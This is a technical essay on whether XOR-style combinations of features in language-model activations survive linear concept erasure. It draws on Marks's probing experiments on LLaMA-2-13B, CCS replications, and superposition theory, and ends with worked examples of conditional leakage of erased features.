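In a more realistic version of the experiment, a character called Alice gave her opinion of each review, "positive" or "negative" at random, before the answer. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the feature may instead represent only whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" are the same word, which is also an XOR of two simple features and has an obvious meaning.

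### Probes for XOR on the city statements

Marks concluded that Shah was right after running experiments meant to show the opposite. He used the city statements with "Alice:" and "Bob:" from the opening example. Each statement and its negation have the same name in front, so the name is uncorrelated with the word "not" and the balanced formulas for w apply.

Marks trained logistic regression probes on activations from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the final token, which is always a full stop, and tested them on a held-out 20% of the statements. The basic features were the name, the presence of "not", and whether the statement is true. For the XORs of these features, the probes had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case he checked. A linear probe can reach at most 75% if the representation is additive, so w is not zero for these pairs. Probes on a control model with shuffled weights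 did not beat 75% on the XOR of the name and "not".

Some of these XORs are more surprising than others. The XOR of "true" and "not" is 1 when exactly one of them holds, which happens exactly when the city lies in the country named. A model needs that fact to judge the statement at all. For example, "Calgary is in Canada" is true and has no "not", so the XOR is 1. "Chicago is not in the United States" is false and has a "not", so the XOR is also 1. "Shanghai is not in Mexico" is true and has a "not", so the XOR is 0. No similar explanation is available for the XOR of the name and "not". Marks chose that pair because he could think of no use for its XOR, so this result is harder to explain.

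He also varied the texts. In one variant, the name came at the end of the statement and the probe read the activation at the name. In another, each input was random text generated by the model, followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". Probes still read the XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy.

The XOR signal can be weak even when accuracy is high. Marks plotted the activations along their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered from the most variation in the activations to the least. "Not" appeared along the first component and the name along the third. Their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onward, and his plot of it uses the seventh to the tenth. In terms of the survival condition, w is short compared with the feature vectors but points largely away from them.

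How well a probe transfers is another indication of the size of w. Suppose that someone trains a probe for A only on inputs with B = 0. If the noise is equally large in all directions, the probe's weights point along u. Among inputs with B = 1, however, A shifts the activation by u + w, so the probe ranks those inputs correctly only if

u·(u + w) > 0.

Marks makes a geometric argument for the same conclusion. If the directions for A, B and their XOR were perpendicular and equally strong, this product would be zero and the probe would do no better than chance on the new inputs. But a probe for truth trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, so the interaction between truth and the name is too weak, or points too far from u, to undo the main effect of truth. Transfer from statements without "not" to statements with it was worse. This fits the meaning of the XOR,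 because a statement without "not" is true exactly when the city and country match, and a probe trained on such statements can learn the match instead of the truth.

### Removing "not" while its XORs stay readable

In the experiment closest to erasure, Marks used the same data but centred the negated and unnegated statements separately, subtracting each group's mean. The two groups then had the same mean, so a linear probe could no longer detect "not". Probes still achieved good accuracy on the XOR of "not" with the name and on the XOR of "not" with truth.

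This edit is the first half of the CCS normalisation, applied to a different feature. With A for the name and B for "not", it leaves cell means of

(A − 1/2)(u + B w).

If w were zero, the cell means would depend only on A, so a probe could detect only the name. In balanced data, the name agrees with the XOR exactly half the time. If the noise is the same in every cell, an additive representation therefore supports 50% accuracy on XOR after centring, compared with 75% before. This makes good accuracy on the centred data stronger evidence of an interaction than the same accuracy on the original activations.

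Centring removes only one of the two constituents, though. "Not" is gone and the name is still there, and XOR can depend on the direction that carries the name. Take w = −1.5u as an example. Along u, the centred cells are at these positions:

| Cell (A, B) | Position along u | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.50 | no |
| (1, 0) | +0.50 | yes |
| (0, 1) | +0.25 | yes |
| (1, 1) | −0.25 | no |

A threshold at zero classifies XOR perfectly. The average position is +0.125 for A = 1 and −0.125 for A = 0, so the name is linearly readable too, and erasing it requires removing the direction u, which also removes all of w. In this example, XOR would still be readable after centring "not", but not after also erasing the name.

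Centring also differs from LEACE and INLP in that it subtracts a vector that depends on the input's label and deletes no direction from the activations. It therefore leaves w at full length even if w lies along the direction that carries "not", whereas a projection would delete it.

Such an overlap is unlikely in LLaMA-2-13B, judging by plots of the principal components. If "not" lies close to the first component and the name close to the third, erasing two directions would leave the sixth and later components, where XOR is visible, nearly untouched. This suggests that the XOR of the name and "not" would remain decodable after both are erased. However, this is an inference from plots, which do not reveal the small parts that a feature's covariance vector can have in many components. Marks did not report running the direct test, which would be to apply LEACE to both labels and refit the XOR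 probe.

### Weaker results in other models

At least one other attempt got a different result. In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a reader described testing an unnamed internal model on 100,000 Amazon product reviews. The reader put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of each review and probed for the XOR of the name and the review's sentiment. Separate probes for the name and the sentiment exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, depending on the layer. The reader expressed low confidence in the result and noted that the setting was not exactly comparable.

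A score of 75% looks like a plain failure, since a probe can get it by computing OR. But the 75% ceiling assumes that both features are perfectly readable. Suppose that a probe can identify sentiment only 90% of the time, even among reviews with the same name. A change in sentiment can then raise the share of inputs above a threshold by at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the additive ceiling for XOR falls to

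1/2 + 1/4 · 0.8 = 70%.

With sentiment at 98%, the ceiling would be 74%. An XOR accuracy of 75% could therefore reflect a weak interaction, and "above 90%" is too vague to tell whether it does. Centring the reviews by name would have been more informative, because the additive baseline would then have been 50% however noisy the sentiment was.

Another commenter tried Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, and found an XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer and at training step 16,000. Both reports are informal, with few details. If accurate, they are evidence against the broad claim that language models represent the XOR of any two features they represent. They don't contradict the result for LLaMA-2-13B, because the models, features and texts were different.

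In a published follow-up, *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the CCS experiments on Mistral-7B and several other models and also found smaller effects. To explain the effects, they proposed that the model gives the XOR of two features its own direction, citing Marks for the evidence. Their remedy averages the activations of the two texts in each pair, clusters these averages, and normalises the "positive" and "negative" texts within each cluster. The average of a pair contains almost no information about the answer word, so the clusters form around other prominent features, such as the inserted word.

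If the clusters match the inserted words, this procedure subtracts the mean of each of the four cells. The term (B − 1/2) w then disappears from the pair differences. The accuracies on review sentiment show how much this helped on Mistral-7B:

| Inserted text | Method | Normalised by answer word | Normalised by answer word and cluster | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
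| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The random words disrupted both methods, as in Chinchilla, and subtracting the cell means reversed much of this effect. Laurito and colleagues applied the cluster step only to the training data, so the improvement comes from a better probe direction and not from easier test data. The improvement is good evidence that a joint effect of the answer word and the inserted word caused the original failure.

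Alice's opinion had a weaker effect. Only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B predicted it, and PCA did about equally well with and without the cluster step. In a third experiment, the prompt says that Alice always answers questions about companies wrongly. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla had predicted her wrong answers. Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce this result on three other models, where CCS stayed accurate with either kind of normalisation.

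The size of w seems to vary a lot with the model and the pair of features. The named models in all these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to the effect's size in current models.

### An inference task that combines two features

The probing experiments so far did not evidently require the model to use the XOR of a name and "not". *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) studied a task whose correct answer is a known combination of two features. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. The second sentence is a copy of the first with one noun phrase replaced by a more general, more specific or unrelated one.

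The answer depends on this relation and on the context around the phrase. "She bought a dog" implies "She bought an animal" because the context is upward monotone, meaning that replacing a term with a more general one keeps the sentence true. The word "no" makes the context downward monotone, which reverses the implication, so "She bought no animal" implies "She bought no dog". Let A be 1 for a downward context and 0 for an upward one, and let B be 1 for a more specific replacement and 0 for a more general one. If the phrases are related, the first sentence implies the second exactly when A and B are equal, so the answer is XOR with yes and no swapped. If the phrases are unrelated, the first sentence doesn't imply the second in either context.

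Rozanova and colleagues tested five versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained for natural language inference, including two RoBERTa models from their earlier work. They took the vector that goes into the model's answer classifier, removed a label from it with INLP, and ran the unchanged classifier on the result. They removed four labels in separate runs: the relation between the phrases, the monotonicity of the context, a joint label for every combination of the two, and the correct answer. The relation and the monotonicity are independent in the dataset.

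Those two models, which had additional training, answered about 80% of the questions correctly before any removal. Their results follow, with probe accuracies in percent and changes in answer accuracy in percentage points.

| Label removed | Probe, first model | Answers, first model | Probe, second model | Answers, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | 80.6 → 40.2 | +0.1 | 62.7 → 26.2 | +0.1 |
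| Monotonicity | 87.7 → 41.4 | −0.1 | 89.8 → 46.5 | 0.0 |
| Joint label | 64.5 → 20.5 | +0.3 | 57.6 → 8.1 | −1.7 |
| Correct answer | 78.1 → 40.6 | −1.6 | 82.8 → 57.9 | −16.5 |

Removing either monotonicity or the relation made almost no difference to the answers. Rozanova and colleagues call this unexpected, since the task depends only on those two features. The algebra of combinations offers a simple explanation for monotonicity. If more general and more specific replacements are equally common, the correct answer has no covariance with monotonicity. A model that has worked out the answer by its last layer can hold it along a separate direction, which erasing monotonicity need not affect. Erasing the relation, however, could remove some of the signal for the answer, because an unrelated phrase always means "no".

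This explanation does not extend to the last two rows. The joint label determines the answer, so if the representations had the same mean for every value of the joint label, they would also have the same mean for both answers, and no linear classifier could beat a constant guess in log loss. Rozanova and colleagues treat the model's answer classifier as linear, yet its accuracy hardly changed. Even removing the correct answer lowered the first model's accuracy by only 1.6 points. INLP may have left linear information behind, since its stopping rule does not guarantee equal means. If it did not, either the classifier used something nonlinear or its accuracy held up while its log loss got worse.

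Rozanova and colleagues warn, based on these results, that a model may still use a feature even if removing it does not hurt performance. Earlier work had argued the opposite, which would imply that the first RoBERTa model makes almost no use of the correct-answer feature when it answers correctly. They suspect that the removal is too small to matter, because a label with two or three classes accounts for only a few of the vectors' many directions, and the same information may be present in several places. Removing a few random directions had no effect on the answers either, so the usual comparison with random directions does not show whether a feature is relevant.

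The other three models answered only about 46% to 57% of the questions correctly before any removal, and some removals improved their accuracy. Erasing the joint label raised one BERT model's accuracy by 13.7 points, and erasing the relation raised that of the RoBERTa model without the additional training by 9.0. A model's answers can therefore change because erasure disrupts patterns that caused errors, as well as because it removes the information that INLP targeted.

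Because of these problems, Rozanova and colleagues also tried the opposite edit, which they call mnestic probing. It keeps only the directions that INLP would have removed. The directions for the joint label and for the correct answer restored performance much faster than random directions did, and the directions for the relation worked nearly as well. Those for monotonicity were not dramatically better than random ones. We would expect this pattern if the last layer mainly holds the finished combination and no longer depends much on monotonicity by itself. However, random directions are a noisy baseline, because as few as three of them sometimes matched the full vector and sometimes did far worse.

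This study has two gaps as evidence about what can still be decoded after erasure. It never removed the relation and the monotonicity together as two separate labels, because its joint label also covers their combination. It also measured the output of the model's own frozen classifier, which can fail to use information that a refitted probe would find. Arora and colleagues' experiment on months comes closer to filling the first gap because it removed the additive terms and kept an interaction, but it too measured the model's answers.

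## Where would a surviving combination come from?

Probes recover XOR almost perfectly on LLaMA-2-13B, even for pairs of features with no obvious reason to interact, which implies a nonzero interaction vector w for those pairs. There are four main explanations. The model may compute the combination because it is useful, A and B may interfere with each other before they reach the activation, nonlinear layers may mix any two features even without training, or the probe may detect a different feature that matches the combination in the dataset. Whether the combination survives erasure depends on the direction each mechanism gives w.

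### Computing the combination because it is useful

A single neuron can compute AND. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which take a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant (the bias), keep the result if it is positive and output zero otherwise. With a weight of 1 on both features and a bias of −1,

ReLU(A + B − 1) = AB.

The sum is 1 when both features hold and at most 0 otherwise. If the neuron writes its output to the residual stream along a vector o, it adds AB·o to the activation, so it contributes o to w. The combination then survives erasure unless o lies in the span of the erased directions. A network that needs AND separately from A and B would benefit from an o outside that span.

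The same argument applies to other functions. A neuron for "A but not B" computes ReLU(A − B) = A − AB and contributes −o. Adding ReLU(B − A) along the same vector gives XOR, which contributes −2o. Of the sixteen yes/no functions of A and B, only six have no product term: the two constants, A, B and their negations. The other ten leave the four cell means on one line after erasure, in the same arrangement up to sign and scale. A successful XOR probe on the erased activations therefore doesn't prove that the model computed XOR, because it may have computed AND or OR.

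With one neuron per pair, 100 features would need 4,950 neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a layer needs far fewer if the features are sparse, meaning only a few are true for any one input. ("Superposition" means storing more features than there are dimensions.) In their construction, each neuron has a weight of 1 on a random subset of the features, a weight of 0 on the rest and a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two features in its subset are true. To read "A and B", one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both.

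The average is 1 when A and B are the only true features. If A and an unrelated feature D are true and B is false, a neuron in the average responds only if its subset also contains D. The average should then be 0, but if each feature enters a subset with probability p, it is about p. This error stays small because the construction makes p small in wide layers and averages over many neurons. If every feature has its own input coordinate, the number of neurons needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

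Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the same task to find out which solution it would learn. The network had 100 inputs, of which three were true at a time, one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, and a linear readout for every pair. It learned a dense circuit, in which every neuron reads every input with one of two weights. Typical values are +0.1 for about three quarters of the weights and −0.25 for the rest. For any two features, the neurons therefore fall into four classes according to the signs of their weights on A and B. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs, their outputs are:

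| Cell (A, B) | Class ++ | Class +− | Class −+ | Class −− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (1, 0) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Write n₊₊, n₊₋, n₋₊ and n₋₋ for the average outputs of the four classes. Two of the possible linear readouts are

AND = 4 (n₊₊ + n₋₋ − n₊₋ − n₋₊),
XOR = (20/3) (n₊₋ + n₋₊ − 2 n₋₋).

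So a linear probe can also read XOR from a layer trained only for ANDs. Newgas points out that the XOR readout needs larger weights than a readout for a single feature. The corresponding readout for A is 4(n₊₊ − n₋₊) + (8/3)(n₊₋ − n₋₋). The four classes contain neurons in the ratio 9:3:3:1. If each class's weight is spread evenly over its neurons, the XOR weight vector is about 3.5 times as long as the one for A.

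This could explain why probes often transfer to new data even when XOR is readable. A probe for A trained only on inputs without B could use either A or XOR, since the two are equal when B is absent. Most training procedures penalise large weights, which favours A. Newgas notes that some penalties can reverse this preference.

The truth table also gives the circuit's interaction vector, which is 0 in class ++, −0.10 in the two mixed classes and +0.05 in class −−. More than 95% of its squared length lies outside the directions that an eraser for A and B must remove, whether the features are true 3% or 50% of the time. XOR and AND would therefore leave a signal in this circuit after erasure, although the other inputs would add noise.

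The circuit depends on sparsity. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were true at once, the network often used other solutions, especially if it had few neurons. One was to output roughly 0.4(A + B) for "A and B". That estimate has no product term, so erasing A and B would erase it too. Some evidence from small trained networks also has another explanation. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* examines a different toy model, which seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Its advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs and vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

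*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a combination in use. Its transformers learned a rule that sets each cell in a row to the XOR of three bits: its own previous value and those of its two neighbours. After the first layer, probes could partly read the neighbours' bits but read the XOR only at chance. After the second layer, they read the XOR with 98.4% accuracy. Removing the second layer's output eliminated all the model's accuracy, but removing the first layer's output also eliminated 79% to 87% of it. The ablations alone therefore do not locate the XOR, but the sudden jump in probe accuracy places it at the second layer.

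### Interference between the two features

A combination can also appear without a dedicated neuron. One commenter on Marks's experiments suggested that a model computes A slightly differently depending on whether B is present. Attention heads could cause this, because each head divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens. If a head carries both features, attending to one leaves less attention for the other.

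A small example shows why this need not survive erasure. Suppose that a head at the full stop attends equally to the name and two other tokens, giving each a weight of 1/3. Replacing "Bob" with "Alice" then shifts the head's output by a/3, where a is the shift with all attention on the name. If the statement also contains "not", and this token gets an equal share, each weight falls to 1/4 and the shift becomes a/4. With A for the name and B for "not", this means

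u = a/3 and w = a/4 − a/3 = −a/12.

In balanced data, the eraser has to remove the vector u′ = u + w/2 = 7a/24 for A. "Not" only weakens the name signal, so w points along the same line as u′, and erasing A removes w too. This kind of interference also doesn't explain the near-perfect XOR accuracy before erasure. Unless "not" shifts the mean along the same line as the name, the four cell means form a trapezoid with the two XOR cells at opposite corners, and no straight line can separate them from the other two.

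The result changes if a second head also carries the name and "not" does not affect its attention. Let this head add a₂/3 for "Alice", with a and a₂ perpendicular and of length 1. The total effect of the name is a/3 + a₂/3 without "not" and a/4 + a₂/3 with it. The interaction vector is still −a/12, but now

u′ = 7a/24 + a₂/3,

which points in a different direction from w. If the effect of "not" itself lies mainly in other directions, about three quarters of w's length lies outside the erased span. The surviving part has a length of about 0.06, a seventh of the length of u′. So the combination survives when B changes the mix of directions that carry A, and it disappears when B scales all of them by the same factor.

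Neurons can produce the same effect. Suppose A and B each push a neuron's input below zero, so its output is ReLU(0.5 − A − B). The output is 0.5 when neither feature holds and 0 in the other three cases, so the neuron contributes 0.5o to w. If A and B also reach the activation through other neurons, o will usually lie partly outside the erased span.

The commenter expected stronger interference in models that compute many features at once, and XOR accuracy somewhat above 50% even in small models. That prediction is easier to test after erasing both features, when a probe can no longer compute OR.

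The commenter also proposed building a network by hand that computes many features but has no circuit for XOR, then checking whether probes can read XOR anyway. The commenter was less confident in another proposal, which was to disable the heads and neurons that matter for A and then probe for XOR. Disabling them could also destroy an XOR computed by a dedicated circuit, since that circuit would need A as an input, or it could leave enough of A for the interference to continue.

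### Random nonlinear mixing

Perhaps nonlinear layers make combinations readable even without training. Consider a ReLU neuron with no bias, a weight g on A and a weight h on B. If nothing else is active, its interaction is

ReLU(g + h) − ReLU(g) − ReLU(h).

This is zero when g and h have the same sign, and minus the smaller of |g| and |h| when their signs differ. About half the neurons in a random layer have weights of opposite sign, so w is almost never zero. For normally distributed weights and many neurons, w is about 60% as long as u and lies almost entirely outside the erased span.

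Hänni and colleagues prove a stronger result that allows for other active features. If the features are sparse and the layer is wide enough, linear readouts can recover the AND of every pair of features from a random layer with little error. They suggest that this could explain Marks's XORs, which would then be readable even if the model never used them. Similarly, when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights had much the same pattern as in the fully trained network.

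Another commenter's experiment shows the limits of this explanation. The commenter passed random vectors of −1s and +1s through ten untrained ReLU blocks with skip connections, which add each block's input to its output. Probes could read the XOR of two coordinates only when the input was highly redundant, with many copies of a shorter vector joined end to end.

A calculation for a single random layer explains why redundancy matters. Suppose that the input holds K independent features, each equally likely to be −1 or +1. For any two of them, the other K − 2 act as noise in each neuron's sum and blur the kink in the ReLU. For large K and random normal weights, this gives

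length of w / length of u′ ≈ 1.6 / √(K − 2).

The ratio is 16% for 102 independent features and 5% for 1,002. Copying a shorter vector reduces K without shortening the input, so w becomes longer relative to the input. Sparsity has a similar effect in 0/1 coding, because a feature that is off adds nothing to the sum. The theorem about sparse features is therefore consistent with the failure to find XOR in dense, non-redundant inputs. The commenter thought features in transformers are often very redundant, though maybe not enough for XOR.

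Marks tested the idea on LLaMA-2-13B. He shuffled every weight matrix along its last dimension, which keeps the overall statistics of the weights but destroys what the model learned. Probes could still detect the name and the presence of "not", but the probe for their XOR did not exceed the 75% accuracy that OR provides. This is good evidence that random mixing alone does not produce the strong XOR signal in the trained model.

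A weaker signal could still be there, since a probe trained on 2,400 examples in 5,120 dimensions could easily miss a short w. Erasing the two features before probing would have been a more sensitive test. The small dataset also caused some probes on the shuffled model to score below 50% on truth. Marks attributed this to the random split, which can put a surplus of true statements about India, for example, in the training set and leave a shortage in the test set.

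Shuffling also destroys the learned heads and neurons that carry A and B through the trained model. The control is therefore evidence against mixing by random weights, but it does not show whether the model learned to compute the combination or whether the combination arises from interference between learned circuits.

### A third feature that matches the combination

If A is "the first name is Michael" and B is "the last name is Jordan", their AND is nearly the same as "this is Michael Jordan". Representing that person helps a model predict his sport, because neither name alone determines it. If the model has a direction for him, a probe can read the AND from it.

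To include imperfect matches, let C be a third feature with the vector c, and let g(A, B) now be the share of inputs in a cell for which C is true. C contributes

[g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0)] c

to the interaction vector. For Michael Jordan, the first share is close to 1 and the other three are close to 0, so the contribution is almost all of c. It is zero if A and B affect the frequency of C additively. In the city statements, "the city lies in the named country" plays the role of C for the XOR of truth and "not".

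The size of this contribution depends on the dataset. Texts about the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan also contain both names, so adding many of them would weaken the link between the AND and the basketball player. If the leftover signal also weakened, the probe was probably detecting the player.

No single feature seems to match the XOR of "Alice" and "not". Marks suggested that a probe might add up weak signals from many features, each slightly correlated with the XOR. He gave this explanation the most weight of those he considered, although he found it surprising that it could produce such accurate probes.

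A rough calculation supports his surprise. Suppose that N features are each true for 52.5% of the inputs where A and B agree and 47.5% of those where they differ, and that the features are otherwise independent, with perpendicular vectors of equal length. On balanced data with no other noise, the best linear probe on the erased activations has an accuracy of about Φ(0.05√N) for XOR. This is 69% with 100 features, and reaching 99% takes about 2,200. If the frequencies are 75% and 25% instead, 16 features are enough for 99%. Near-perfect accuracy therefore requires either a great many features weakly related to XOR or a few strongly related ones.

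### Usefulness or accident?

Marks and Shah disagreed about how surprising the XORs are. Marks could see no use for most of those he tested. Shah replied that it is hard to know what helps a model predict the next token. "Not" reverses the meaning of a statement, so an XOR with "not" may be useful for that prediction. Marks agreed that this was a sensible hypothesis for "not", but pointed to a harder case, the XOR of "true" and "banana" in his random texts. Shah thought this kind of XOR was probably a by-product.

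A model could compute an XOR it never uses as a byproduct of a generally useful strategy. Marks considered the possibility that models compute many XORs indiscriminately because early layers lack the information to select the ones later layers will use. Another commenter found this plausible, since early layers have little information about the task. If so, XORs should be rarer in models trained to be sparse, or in smaller models trained to imitate the original. Neither test would be conclusive, because both changes could also reduce XORs caused by interference between crowded circuits.

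Marks objected that a model that does this should also combine XORs with each other, and the number of those combinations grows exponentially. To stop at pairs, it would need some way to distinguish basic features from derived ones. Shah thought it would stop at pairs anyway. He argued that if XORs are accidental, they probably get weaker with every feature added, and if they are useful, XORs of three or more features are much less useful than XORs of two. He expected some XORs to be accidental and others to be useful.

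Marks and Shah also discussed why basic features seem to be more salient than their XORs, meaning that activations vary more along the basic features' directions. This would help explain why probes trained on one kind of text often work on another. Shah offered a reason under each hypothesis. He suggested that accidental XORs are weak because interference is weak, and that useful features get larger activations because they reduce the training loss more. Marks pointed out that some XORs, such as the truth of a statement, are useful and salient, so something in the model must treat them differently from other XORs. Shah thought larger weights would be enough, without a separate record of which features are basic.

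A weak XOR is not necessarily an accident, as Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks to output two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was a four-way XOR, which is true when an odd number of four other inputs are true. The networks learned both perfectly and had a separate output for each, so the two features were equally useful.

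*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained only about 5%. Since variance grows with the square of distance, the difference of means was more than three times as long for the easy feature as for the hard one. The first two principal components showed only the easy feature. The XOR of the name and "not" in LLaMA-2-13B similarly did not show up in the first few components, but the model may still use it.

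Learning order explains part of the gap. When the networks learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Another part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in different ways. It can build XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and the intermediate steps leave different patterns in the activations. Some of the variance involved in computing XOR may therefore not line up with the value of XOR. Lampinen and colleagues found that the gap disappeared only when the network learned the hard feature first and they also counted the variance explained by every pattern of the four relevant inputs.

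These results also complicate Shah's explanation of salience. Two features with the same usefulness differed tenfold in variance, so features can differ in salience without differing in usefulness.

### Which origins can leftover decodability tell apart?

Any two origins that produce the same Pw (the part of w that the eraser preserves) and the same noise give the same leftover decodability. A clear linear signal does rule out interference that only scales the whole vector for A. It does not distinguish a combination that the model computes deliberately from other kinds of interference, random mixing or a third feature. Separating those takes other evidence:

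| Origin | Linear signal after erasing A and B? | Evidence that would support this origin |
|---|---|---|
| The model computes the combination | Yes, unless its output direction lies in the erased span | The signal appears at a particular layer, and removing just that signal damages a task that needs the combination |
| B scales the whole vector for A | No | A's vector gets longer or shorter when B is present but keeps its direction |
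| B changes the mix of directions that carry A | Yes, often weak | The signal changes with the amount of competition between A and B in shared heads or neurons |
| Random mixing | Yes, but weak if many independent features are active | An equally strong signal appears in a model with shuffled weights |
| A third feature matches the combination | Yes, unless that feature's direction lies in the erased span | The signal fades on data where the third feature and the combination come apart |

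A missing signal is just as ambiguous, since the eraser may have removed the combination's direction. Several origins can also contribute to the interaction vector at once, and the vector is the sum of their contributions. Two opposite contributions can cancel, leaving no linear signal although both mechanisms are active.

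## Can a surviving combination bring an erased feature back?

A surviving XOR can bring an erased feature back for any reader who also has the other feature. Write X for A XOR B. Taking the XOR with B a second time returns A:

A = B XOR X = B + X − 2BX.

In the city statements, if you know that a statement contains "not" and that exactly one of the two features holds, you also know that it starts with "Bob:".

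### Erasing only one feature

Suppose that an eraser removes only A, and that the features are balanced and independent. If P now stands for the matrix of this smaller edit, the erased activation is

Px = constant + B Pv′ + (A − 1/2)(B − 1/2) Pw + P(noise).

The cell means, measured along the two remaining vectors, are:

| Cell (A, B) | Along Pv′ | Along Pw |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | +0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −0.25 |
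| (0, 1) | 1 | −0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | +0.25 |

If Pv′ and Pw point in different directions, the two cells with A = 1 are at opposite corners of a parallelogram. The erasure makes A the XOR of two readable features, so no line separates the cells with A = 1 from those with A = 0.

A nonlinear reader needs very little to undo this. Two ReLU neurons are enough, because

ReLU(B − X) + ReLU(X − B) = A.

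The same reasoning applies to Marks's centring experiment on LLaMA-2-13B, with the features' roles swapped. Probes still recovered the name and its XOR with "not", and these two values together determine "not". If one probe is wrong on 1% of inputs and the other on 5%, combining their answers gives the wrong value for "not" on at most 6%, because the result is wrong only when exactly one probe is wrong. Nobody reports having run this check, but the centred activations evidently still contained most of the information about "not".

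### Erasing both features

If the eraser also removes B, the term with Pv′ disappears, leaving only the multiple of Pw and the noise. For each value of A, half of the inputs sit at +0.25 Pw and half at −0.25 Pw. If the noise is the same in every cell, the activations have the same distribution for both values of A, so no classifier, linear or not, can learn anything about A from them.

A reader who knows B can recover A from the surviving combination. Among statements with "not", those with "Alice" are at +0.25 Pw and those with "Bob" are at −0.25 Pw. Among statements without "not", the positions are reversed. The one-time pad in cryptography works the same way. The XOR of a message and a random key looks random, but anyone who holds the key can recover the message.

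Conditional leakage is information about an erased feature that a reader can recover once they know the value of another feature. In the worked example with an interaction of length 0.2 and noise of 0.1, the erased activations predict A with an AUROC of 0.5 when B is unknown. For each value of B, the AUROC among inputs with that value is 0.76, the same as for XOR.

To get 0.76 in both groups, the reader has to reverse the direction of the score from one group to the other. A logistic regression that receives B as an extra input cannot do this, because it uses the same weights on the activation in both groups. It would score 0.76 in one group and 0.24 in the other. A test for this kind of leakage therefore needs a separate linear probe for each group, or a nonlinear classifier.

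If the features are independent, the leftover hides A completely only when B is true for half of the inputs. That is exactly when A is as common among inputs with X = 1 as it is overall. Suppose instead that each feature is true for 10% of inputs. After erasure, an input at +0.81 Pw always has A, an input at −0.09 Pw has it half of the time, and an input at +0.01 Pw never has it. Without noise, ranking inputs by these probabilities gives an AUROC of 0.955 for A, without using B. A fitted logistic probe still gives every input the same probability.

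For linear probes, conditional leakage after erasing both features is equivalent to the survival of the combination. With cell shares s and the constant k from the formula for correlated features, switching A on moves the mean activation by

k (1/s₁₁ + 1/s₀₁) Pw when B = 1, and by −k (1/s₁₀ + 1/s₀₀) Pw when B = 0.

If all four cells occur, both shifts are nonzero exactly when Pw is nonzero. So whenever a linear trace of AND or XOR remains, A leaks linearly within each group of B, and B leaks linearly within each group of A.

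### Why guardedness does not carry over to groups

He and colleagues prove a more general result about erasing a single feature. Let q be the share of inputs with B = 1. For each value b of B, let rᵦ be the share of inputs in that group with A = 1, let μᵦ be the group's mean activation, and let cᵦ be the covariance of the activations with A inside the group. The law of total covariance gives

Cov(x, A) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

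The first two terms average the covariances inside the groups. The last term arises when the groups differ both in their mean activation and in how often A is true.

Linear erasure of A sets the left side to zero. If A and B are independent, r₁ equals r₀ and the last term vanishes, so

(1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ = 0.

This only requires the two covariances to cancel on average, and each can still be large. In the balanced example they are −Pw/8 and +Pw/8. If the two covariances were nonzero and not parallel before erasure, LEACE can't eliminate both because it removes only one direction, so at least one group keeps linear information about A.

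A stronger eraser doesn't solve the problem either. He and colleagues give the example of two independent fair bits, A and B, and a representation that contains only their XOR. The representation is fully independent of A, which is the most an eraser aimed only at A could achieve, but anyone who knows B can recover A from it.

### When the two features are associated

If the features are independent, both groups may be free of linear information about A after erasure. If they are associated, so that r₁ and r₀ differ, an eraser for A must either remove the linear signal for B or leave linear information about A in at least one group. Suppose B is still linearly readable after erasure, so that μ₁ and μ₀ differ. The last term of the covariance formula is then nonzero. Since the total is zero, the covariances within the groups must offset that term, so at least one of them is nonzero.

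A numerical case illustrates the conflict. Let A and B each be true half of the time and agree in 80% of inputs, and suppose that some linear score rises by 1 when B becomes true, whatever the value of A. B is true for 80% of inputs with A and 20% of those without, so B alone would raise the average score of the inputs with A by 0.6. Guardedness requires equal averages. The inputs with A must therefore sit 0.6 lower than other inputs with the same value of B:

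| Cell (A, B) | Share of data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 40% | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 10% | −0.6 |
| (0, 1) | 10% | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 40% | 0.4 |

The average score is 0.2 both with and without A, but A lowers the score by the same amount whether or not B is present. Anyone who knows B can therefore use the score to rank inputs by A. A logistic regression can do this with B as an extra input and no interaction term.

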